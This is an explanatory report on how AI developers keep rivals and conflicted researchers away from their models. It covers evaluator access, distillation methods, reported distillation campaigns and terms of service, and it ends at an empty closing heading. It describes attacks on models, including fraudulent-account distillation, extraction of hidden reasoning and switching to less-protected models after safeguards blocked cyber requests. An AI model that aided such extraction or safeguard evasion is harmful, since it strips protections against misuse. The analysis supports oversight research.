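# Excluding competitors and conflicted researchers from access to AI models

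## Who is kept out of AI models, and why it matters for outside scrutiny

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train AI models and decide who may use them. They sell access to almost anyone who will pay, but their contracts forbid customers to build a competing model with the service or its outputs (the text, code or anything else the model returns). They also turn away some companies because of who owns them, and have occasionally closed competitors' accounts.

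Excluding competitors from AI models is more than an ordinary commercial matter because the people who check the models need access too. Outside scrutiny means testing, criticism or reporting by people the developer does not control, and they use the same accounts and interfaces that a competitor would. A rule against competitors can therefore also stop an external evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer that tests a model's abilities, safety or honesty.

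Developers make many of these exclusions because they worry about their models being copied. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when another company distils their model without permission (unauthorised distillation).

### Levels of access

Most people use AI models through public chat products such as ChatGPT or Claude. They see little of how a model reached its answer, because developers now mostly hide or summarise the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working a model produces before its final answer. A journalist can find a bad answer through a chat product, but measuring how often bad answers occur takes far more questions than is practical to type by hand.

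The API is the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model and receives its answers, in very large numbers if the customer pays for them. Start-ups build products on it and researchers run tests on it, but it is also the natural place to collect outputs for training a copy of the model. Evaluators who use the API work with the model as the developer sells it, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with that. Limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics, and the safeguards on the released product can hide what the model is able to do. For example, a refusal to help grow a pathogen looks much the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard has blocked the answer.

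Testing a model after release also comes too late to affect the release, so some evaluators get early access. OpenAI has let outside groups test early checkpoints (saved versions of a model from before its launch) since GPT-4, and the tests for GPT-5 included deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Evaluators often have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had one week. Early access can also cover models that are not products. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with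 raw reasoning traces.

At the deepest level of access, the evaluator works inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in October 2026. The team has six members, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

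Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access in September, but OpenAI launched something narrower in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit lab gets six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the six, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI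 replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Evaluators differ in how much of the model they can see, as well as in how close they are to the company. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access (sending requests and reading outputs), grey-box access (seeing some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and being able to train the model further on one's own data) and white-box access (seeing all of the internal calculations). Deeper access gives more reliable results, but it also reveals more about the model, since someone who analyses those word probabilities can work out parts of its size and design.

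### Three groups that exclusion can hit

Rival developers are the obvious targets for exclusion. Anthropic, for example, revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article whose text is credited to ChatGPT-6, includes this among its cases.

Customers can lose access because a rival owns them or might soon, even if they have never trained a model. In June 2025, Anthropic curtailed direct access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that sells a coding assistant, while reports suggested that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a policy of not selling Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic cites national security as the reason, and the policy applies regardless of what a particular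 subsidiary wants the model for.

Developers may also exclude researchers with a conflict of interest, which is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias their findings or tempt them to misuse what access reveals. The tie may be to a rival or to the developer itself. A researcher who consults for a rival could leak the developer's confidential information. One who hopes for a job at the developer could report findings that are too favorable, which would mislead everyone else. The developer therefore has good reason to screen for ties to rivals and much less reason to screen for ties to itself.

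Friendly ties can be hard to see. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in a standard evaluators wrote for themselves misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot address an evaluator's hope of getting access again. Goodfire, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI's models from the inside, is an awkward example. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to press reports cited by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire reportedly declined, which speaks in its favour, but such an offer still puts it in a different position from other evaluators. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* do include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

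One person can fall into two of these groups at once. Suppose an engineer works four days a week at a start-up that makes a coding assistant. The start-up is a customer of the developer, and one of the developer's rivals has just bought it. On Fridays, the engineer helps a university team test the developer's model for security faults. She is therefore both an employee of a rival-owned customer and a researcher with a tie to a rival. If the developer closes only the start-up's account, she can continue testing the model and may take what she learns back to the start-up. If the developer bars her by name, it removes that risk, but the university loses a tester who might have found a fault.

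### The reasons on each side

Developers give three reasons for keeping people out, and they do not all apply to the same people.

The commercial reason for excluding competitors is to protect the developer's investment. Training a leading model is expensive, and Anthropic argues that a competitor can use distillation to acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic is an interested party, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the companies' models improved.

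Safety is another reason to exclude competitors. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and add filters. A copy trained on a model's outputs may have its abilities without the refusals, and if the copy's maker releases it for anyone to download, no one can recall it. This argument is serious and appeals to people with no stake in Anthropic's revenue. It is also a prediction, because Anthropic calls the copies "unlikely to retain those safeguards" but reports no test of them.

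Neither of these is a strong reason to exclude an evaluator who doesn't train models. The third reason, the risk of leaking confidential information, does apply to such evaluators, and it grows stronger with each level of access. An evaluator inside the company may learn how the developer trains its models, how much computing power it uses and where its safeguards are weak. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who serve several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

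This worry kept evidence from the public in November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which gave readers more reason to want to see it. In the exercise with four developers earlier in the year, by contrast, METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no further redactions mattered to its conclusions.

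Against all this stands a simple argument for access: a developer should not choose all of its own examiners. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the case at length. Most outside assessments, they write, rely on public information and public products, which seldom show under what conditions a test took place or whether someone softened a bad result. When developers do grant more, they do it through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, the scope and the publication of the work. Other industries have a poor record with companies "checking their own homework". (Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to get more of this work. That is a reason to read their recommendations with some care, though hardly a refutation.)

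In the Transluce pilot, OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for further access and can ask for redactions. The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control, and will report which requests OpenAI declined. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted findings. Payment can also give a developer influence over its evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, though in announcing this, the company said pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

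Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that developers may keep some secrets. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 people including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also allows time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property. But the signatories want to take some choices away from the developer. They call for several evaluating organisations at each company instead of one, no payment that depends on the findings, and protection from retaliation for unflattering findings. They also want broader access for independent researchers, because a few teams inside the companies cannot replace everyone outside.

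### Two possible errors

Whoever decides on access can mistakenly admit someone who would copy the model or exclude someone who would scrutinize it. A false positive occurs when the developer's checks flag a legitimate user as a rule-breaker.

Copying a model and testing it can look alike. Anthropic says that a single prompt from a distillation campaign may seem harmless, but that the overall pattern reveals the copying: huge volume in a few areas, repetitive structure, and content that is valuable for training a model. But a researcher measuring how well a model writes code also sends thousands of similar requests in one narrow area, and may well ask the model to spell out its reasoning.

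Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 copiers and 50 researchers all send heavy, repetitive traffic. The developer bans every account that sends more than 10,000 similar requests a day, which catches 60 copiers and 5 researchers. To catch more of the 40 copiers it missed, it lowers the limit to 2,000. Now it misses only 10 copiers, but it has banned 25 researchers. If the developer can judge accounts only by their traffic, changing the limit can't reduce both the number of copiers it misses and the number of researchers it bans.

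Identity checks have the same problem. After the campaigns of early 2026, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because impostors had most often used those routes. Honest students and security researchers would use them too, and Anthropic did not say how many of these people the stricter checks turned away. Screening insiders for ties to competitors involves a similar trade-off. A developer that refused everyone who had ever worked for a competitor would leak less, but would also lose many of the people who understand how such models work.

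A developer that gives access to someone who copies its model loses money and knows whom to blame. When it shuts out a researcher who would have scrutinized the model, the harm falls mostly on the public, and nobody can identify that harm because nobody knows what the tests would have found. A developer left to itself would therefore probably err on the side of exclusion. But developers also benefit from good evaluators, because outside testers find blind spots, and customers and governments have more confidence in safety claims that someone else has checked. Developers often invite such testing when no law requires it. Even so, a developer that welcomes evaluators in general can still be willing to exclude a particular critic.

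Better information can reduce both errors at once. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the risks of deeper access with methods that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and testing through an API so that the model never leaves the developer's servers. These methods take staff time and suit a team of six whose names the developer knows. They are much less useful for a graduate student with an ordinary API account, whom the developer has never met and may know only from the account's traffic.

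## What a rival gains by training on another model's outputs

Defences against copying also restrict some honest researchers. Whether the defences are still justified depends partly on how much a copier would gain without them. That gain varies a lot with what the copier can collect and how it then trains its own model.

### How distillation works

A company that wants to distil a rival's model first needs prompts. It can take them from public datasets or its own users' conversations, or have a model write them. It can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often, as CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out. The company sends the prompts to the rival's model through the API and saves the answers. Then it throws out the bad ones, for example by running code to see whether it passes a test or checking numerical answers against known solutions.

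Finally, the company fine-tunes the student, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This adjusts the student's internal numbers to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to each prompt. The student is usually capable before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell afterwards how much of its ability came from the teacher.

The original method used more than the teacher's answers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A neural network gives every possible answer i a score zᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

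pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all possible answers j, and T is the "temperature". At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T brings them closer together without changing their order. Suppose a model predicts the next word after "Take the tablets with" and gives "food" 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%. At T = 2 these become about 54%, 32% and 14%. The softened probabilities give the student a clearer signal about the teacher's second and third choices, which it would not see if it received only the word "food".

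The student then trains to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far it is from its targets:

L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q₁)

Here p is the teacher's softened probabilities and q is the student's, at the same temperature. The student's ordinary probabilities are q₁, and y is the correct answer, written as a probability of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities match the target. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct answers. The factor T² compensates for softening, which weakens the training signal by roughly that factor. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher's softened probabilities, compared with 67 for the much larger teacher.

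A rival using an API that returns only text never sees p, so it cannot compute the first term. It has to treat the teacher's whole answer as if every word of it were correct:

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's t-th token (a word or piece of a word). The student learns to predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it. The rival could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, since "water" would come back about a quarter of the time. But it would have to pay for every repeat. A reasoning trace partly makes up for the missing probabilities because it contains many intermediate steps that the final answer leaves out. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) starts from this difference between the 2015 method and the collection of API answers that developers now complain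 about.

### The teacher as a grader

A rival can also use the teacher model to score the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A simple program can score arithmetic, but scoring a legal memo or a plan for a large software project takes judgement, which a stronger model can supply by scoring each answer against a rubric. The student may never be trained on an answer the teacher wrote, and it can learn to write better answers than the teacher would have, provided the teacher scores them higher.

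Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader of this kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, also had Claude judge other models' outputs, as well as filter training data and write new tasks. Hiding the reasoning trace does little to prevent this, because a score is useful without the reasoning behind it. Grading also closely resembles evaluation, since external evaluators often use one model to mark another's answers.

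### How much ability transfers

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and got what looked like low-cost copies of it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Human raters found the results competitive with ChatGPT, but the models had picked up its style and very little of its knowledge. In more targeted tests, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data did not cover heavily.

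DeepSeek used the method with much better results in January 2025. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), it generated around 800,000 examples with its reasoning model R1, filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them, with no reinforcement learning. The resulting models ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that the 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, while a base model of the same size that it trained with large-scale reinforcement learning solved only 47.0%.

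These two results are compatible because the student models of 2023 were trained mostly on finished answers, while R1's students were trained on long worked solutions and started from better models.

DeepSeek also owned the teacher model, R1, and could read everything it wrote. A rival using an API usually gets only a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much that matters. OpenAI had one of its Astra-class models do programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that users can see and the other on the full reasoning traces, and gave both light reinforcement learning afterwards. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench measures how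 far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another test of cybersecurity skill.

| Test | Stage | Student given summaries | Student given full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
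| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count, where the student trained on full traces scored higher every time. But on SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, compared with the 12 points that had separated the two students beforehand. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, with 18.0% for summaries and 13.6% for full traces. OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of ability, and plans to test other students and training procedures. It has an interest in that conclusion, though it published the contrary evidence.

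Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more pessimistic about hiding traces. They found that once a student had gone through reinforcement learning, data easily available from current APIs could improve its reasoning as much as full hidden traces. The two teams' results may differ because of their tasks, budgets or amount of further training. Either way, a rival that can run its own reinforcement learning still gains a good deal from the outputs ordinary customers see.

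Some of the gain may not come from the teacher. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained models for financial reasoning at the AI company CTGT and found that a student that learned from its own outputs reached the same score as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. This is one company's result in a single field, but it shows why a fair test needs to include a student that had the same amount of training and no outside teacher.

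### The campaigns that Anthropic reported

In its February accusation, Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said that DeepSeek sought reasoning, grading and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions, while the other two concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

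By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave totals for five of them, all for periods in 2026. The daily averages here are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
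| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning it collected to help train three generations of its Qwen models. It also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If this is right, some people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending confidential material to an American company. A distiller can also obtain Claude's outputs without querying it directly. Of the remaining two companies, Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models.

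### What exchange counts can prove

A count of exchanges is decent evidence of scale. Sending 151 million requests takes deliberate effort, and a company that moves to a second set of false accounts after losing the first, as Anthropic says Alibaba did, presumably thinks the outputs justify that effort. But the count doesn't show which company was responsible. Anthropic says it worked that out by matching network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, observations by other firms. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. They have even less evidence about who ran a campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026 and partly attributed to people working for Moonshot. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and said it was withholding further information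 for security reasons.

A count of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a student improved. One exchange may be a single grade and another a long worked solution, so exchanges are a poor unit for comparing the 150,000 of February or Alibaba's 151 million with the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to make its R1 students. A coding assistant sends a new request after almost every step, so if a typical task took 50 steps (an invented figure), 151 million exchanges would amount to about 3 million tasks. Many answers will also be filtered out. Anthropic itself says that most of the 3 million exchanges it counted over ten days in Zhipu's case went to cleaning up outputs that Zhipu had already distilled.

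Small counts can mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's July campaign involved only 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users at its two-day peak, but the prompts were after hidden reasoning, which is worth more per answer than ordinary text. (日本時事新聞 notes that the figure counts attempts, including failures.)

To measure the gain properly, someone would have to train two copies of the same student model, one with the teacher's outputs and one without, and compare them. The accused companies are unlikely to publish such a comparison. The most relevant evidence available is Anthropic's statement that its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic gives no scores or details of the student models.

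ByteDance's founder reportedly forbade researchers to distil rival models in 2023, and several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic has accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. One would expect this if distillation helped a lot, but ByteDance is only one company and may have fallen behind for other reasons.

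### Does a copy lose the safeguards?

Training on another model's answers cannot reproduce all of its safeguards. A filter that blocks dangerous requests, for example, is separate software on the developer's servers. The new model can learn to refuse requests if its training data contains refusals. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that their imitations of ChatGPT produced less toxic text than the models they started from. But a company that collects only useful answers will have few refusals in its data, and it may filter those out.

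In the CTGT experiment, the teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was far more likely to censor answers on subjects sensitive to China than on matched control questions. Yu and colleagues trained student models on its outputs, and the students became better at finance without becoming more censored. This supports the idea that a student can acquire a skill without the teacher's restrictions, although censorship is not a safeguard against biological weapons.

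Anthropic says a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. OpenAI's experiment had a similar result for cybersecurity, where student models trained on full traces of programming and defensive work scored higher on a test of exploiting software. But the teacher model's safeguards can limit what a rival collects. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model that it judged to be less protected.

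Whether a copied model has safeguards depends on the company that copies it. The safety argument is therefore strong against a company that releases capable models for anyone to download with little protection, but much weaker against a rival that already tests and protects its models, even though that rival could do just as much commercial harm.

### Is the complaint consistent?

American developers argue that distillation lets rivals keep pace without paying for the research. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Anthropic says the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and uses this claim to defend the export controls on advanced chips that it has long supported.

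Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks this way of talking confuses distillation with the abusive methods some companies use to do it. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he objects to companies that use false identities or trick a model into revealing hidden reasoning, and wants developers to be able to stop them. Distillation itself is standard practice, including at Ai2, whose Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. When asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Lambert also doubts that one can easily say how much a particular teacher contributed to a modern model. A company might use GPT to create data for a small document-reading model, use that model to produce far more data, and train a third model on the result, which would make it hard to say whether the third model is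 a copy of GPT.

Lambert relays an argument by Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital that distillation may even help the leading developers. A company that relies on copying may never learn the techniques it would need to overtake the leaders, so cutting it off could make it a stronger competitor in the long run. This is speculative, and a long-run benefit would do little for a developer that is losing customers now.

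Others think the developers have no right to complain. OpenAI and Anthropic trained on text without its authors' permission, and now object when someone trains on their models' outputs. aicopyright's *distilling the arguments down* compares the developers' complaint to that of authors and publishers, and cites a headline from the news site 404 Media that mocked OpenAI for being angry that DeepSeek might have taken data OpenAI had itself taken from the public.

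The charge that developers are inconsistent has some force, although their inconsistency would not make an unsafe copy any safer. A developer that says learning from published text is fair needs to explain why learning from text it has sold is not. It can point to the false accounts and stolen payment cards, which would be wrong whatever the accounts were for, and to the contract its customers agreed to, since readers of a public web page usually signed nothing. Neither answer shows that training on outputs is wrong in itself. Anthropic's February complaint is accordingly based on breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions, so its strength depends largely on what those terms forbid.

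## Terms of service that forbid building competing models

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the company behind the Grok models all forbid customers to build competing models, but they word the ban differently. The differences matter more to honest users than to copiers. A company that opens accounts under false names knows it is breaking the rules under any wording, but a researcher who wants to train a small model on a few thousand chatbot answers has to work out whether the rules allow it.

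### What developers forbid

In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), from the same month, barred customers from using the services to develop any machine learning models, competing or not. Google's current terms for developers, the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), limit the ban to models that compete with the Gemini API and related services.

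xAI, which makes Grok, moved in the opposite direction. xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses used to forbid helping to develop anything "similar to or competitive with" its services. The company is now called SpaceXSI. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated in October, business customers may not train any AI system on Grok's outputs unless their order form allows it. Whether the system competes no longer matters.

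Anthropic's rule for businesses is in its undated *Commercial Terms of Service*. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to contracts, lists a version that took effect on 17 June 2025. OpenAI has one set of terms for individuals, its *Terms of Use* (2026), and another for businesses. It defined its exceptions for businesses in a May 2025 agreement, and its business terms are now dated 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

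Some developers allow training on their models' outputs. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024, and its April 2025 licence for Llama 4 only requires anyone who distributes a model improved this way to start its name with "Llama". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard licence with almost no conditions, and stated that people may distil the model.

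| Terms | Whom they bind | What they bar | Exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business, undated | Business customers, who answer for their whole account | Using the service to build a competing product or train a competing model; resale; reverse engineering | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves | Suspension on reasonable belief of a breach; termination |
| OpenAI, business, May 2025 | Business customers, their affiliates and users | Using outputs to develop competing models; reverse engineering, including model extraction | Classifiers and similar models kept in-house; fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service | Suspension; termination if the customer does not fix a material breach within 30 days |
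| OpenAI, individuals, January 2026 | Anyone with a personal account | Using outputs to develop competing models; extracting outputs automatically; reverse engineering | None | Suspension or loss of the account, with an appeal |
| Google, Gemini API, March 2026 | Developers who use the API | Using the service to develop competing models; reverse engineering or replicating it | None | Left to Google's general API terms |
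| SpaceXSI, business, October 2026 | Business customers, who answer for their users | Training any AI system on outputs | Whatever the order form allows | Blocking without notice; suspension; termination |
| Meta, Llama 4, April 2025 | Anyone who uses the model | No ban on training, but a naming rule | Not needed | Loss of the licence |
| DeepSeek, R1, January 2025 | Anyone who copies the model | No ban on training | Not needed | None for training |

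None of the restrictive clauses has an exception for research, so a university needs permission just as a company does. Buying access through a cloud provider doesn't avoid the restrictions. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that customers who get Claude from Amazon must accept Anthropic's commercial terms.

Anthropic and SpaceXSI can also end a business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so they don't need a competing-model clause to cut off a rival, though a breach lets them act sooner. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement doesn't give it this general right, which makes the clause more useful to OpenAI.

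### Anthropic's clause, word by word

Under Anthropic's clause, customers "must not attempt" the things it lists, so a company that collects a million answers to train a competing model has broken the contract even if it then abandons the model.

The first item on the list is to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". Whether this applies depends on the customer's purpose at the time of access. Suppose a retailer uses Claude for a year to answer customers' emails and then decides to train a chatbot on the archive. It could argue that it did not access Claude to build anything. It could not make that argument under OpenAI's wording, which bars using outputs to develop a competing model, whatever the customer first wanted them for.

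The phrase "product or service" covers much more than models. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, Claude Code, and some of its customers sell coding assistants that run on Claude. Taken literally, the clause forbids these customers' products, even though another part of the terms lets customers use Claude to power products they sell. A court would probably try to reconcile the two provisions, but a customer in this position has reason to get Anthropic's approval in writing.

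The clause continues "including to train competing AI models". Elsewhere in the terms, Anthropic says that "including" does not limit what comes before it, so training is only an example. A rival that had Claude write the software for its training runs, but used none of Claude's answers as training data, would probably also breach the clause. The clause then bans resale, which Anthropic did not mention in an older version.

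Exceptions must be "expressly approved by Anthropic", so a customer can't treat Anthropic's silence as permission, even if Anthropic knew about the project. Customers also may not "support any third party's attempt", which would cover a data vendor that knowingly sells Claude transcripts to a rival developer.

The terms do not define "competing". Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against whoever wrote it, which would help the customer here. But Anthropic's terms also provide that neither party counts as the drafter, a common provision meant to remove that advantage.

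### What counts as competing

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to use outputs to train tools for tasks such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and semantic search (finding text by its meaning). It prohibits using outputs to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation.

The page also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", with no mention of competition. But someone training a sentiment classifier on Claude's outputs will usually have Claude label reviews as positive or negative, then train the classifier to give the same labels, which makes those labels training targets. The page therefore allows the classifier but appears to forbid the usual way of making it. It also opens by saying that customers need written permission to train any AI model. The commercial terms don't include this page in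 their list of documents that make up the contract, so a customer who followed it might not be able to hold Anthropic to it.

"Competing" could mean that a model does the same kind of job as the developer's, or that it could take the developer's customers. A weak chatbot that a student gives away competes in the first sense but hardly in the second. Anthropic's help page is closer to the first sense. Google's clause names the services that a model must not compete with, which suggests the second sense, but Google does not say how much overlap it allows.

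Suppose a university group collects 50,000 answers from a commercial model. It uses them to fine-tune an open model with one billion parameters, to study how political bias passes from the commercial model to the open one, and publishes the fine-tuned model so others can check the work. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues did something similar with ChatGPT's answers in 2023. Anthropic's help page forbids this without written permission because the fine-tuned model generates open-ended text. OpenAI's exception doesn't apply, since it covers only models that mainly classify or organise data and that the customer keeps in-house. The group could still argue that its model is too weak to compete with OpenAI, but that would be risky. If it used a script to collect the answers through a personal ChatGPT account, it would break OpenAI's separate ban on automatic extraction, whatever the answers were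 for. SpaceXSI's terms forbid the project unless the university negotiates permission.

The terms are more likely to allow a start-up to train a search ranker, a model that orders search results by relevance. Anthropic lists semantic search tools among the permitted uses. OpenAI also allows models that organise data, and its business terms already had a similar exception in August 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). But under the 2025 wording, the start-up may not distribute the ranker or make it "commercially available to third parties". If it sells the ranker to shops as software, the exception doesn't apply, and it has to argue that a ranker doesn't compete with OpenAI. The exception probably does apply if the start-up runs the ranker on its own website, because customers see only the search results. Google also restricts search companies by forbidding customers to train on answers that Gemini produces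 with the help of Google Search, even if the model they train doesn't compete with anything.

Suppose a rival developer sends 5,000 test questions to Claude and publishes the scores beside those of its own model. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bans benchmarking, and measuring a model is different from building one. But if the rival's engineers see that Claude does better on tax questions and spend the next month improving their own model's tax answers, Anthropic could say that they accessed Claude to build a competing product. That reading would forbid almost any comparison by a rival, since companies generally test competitors' products to improve their own. Training the rival's model on Claude's tax answers would be a much clearer breach.

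### Would a court enforce the clause?

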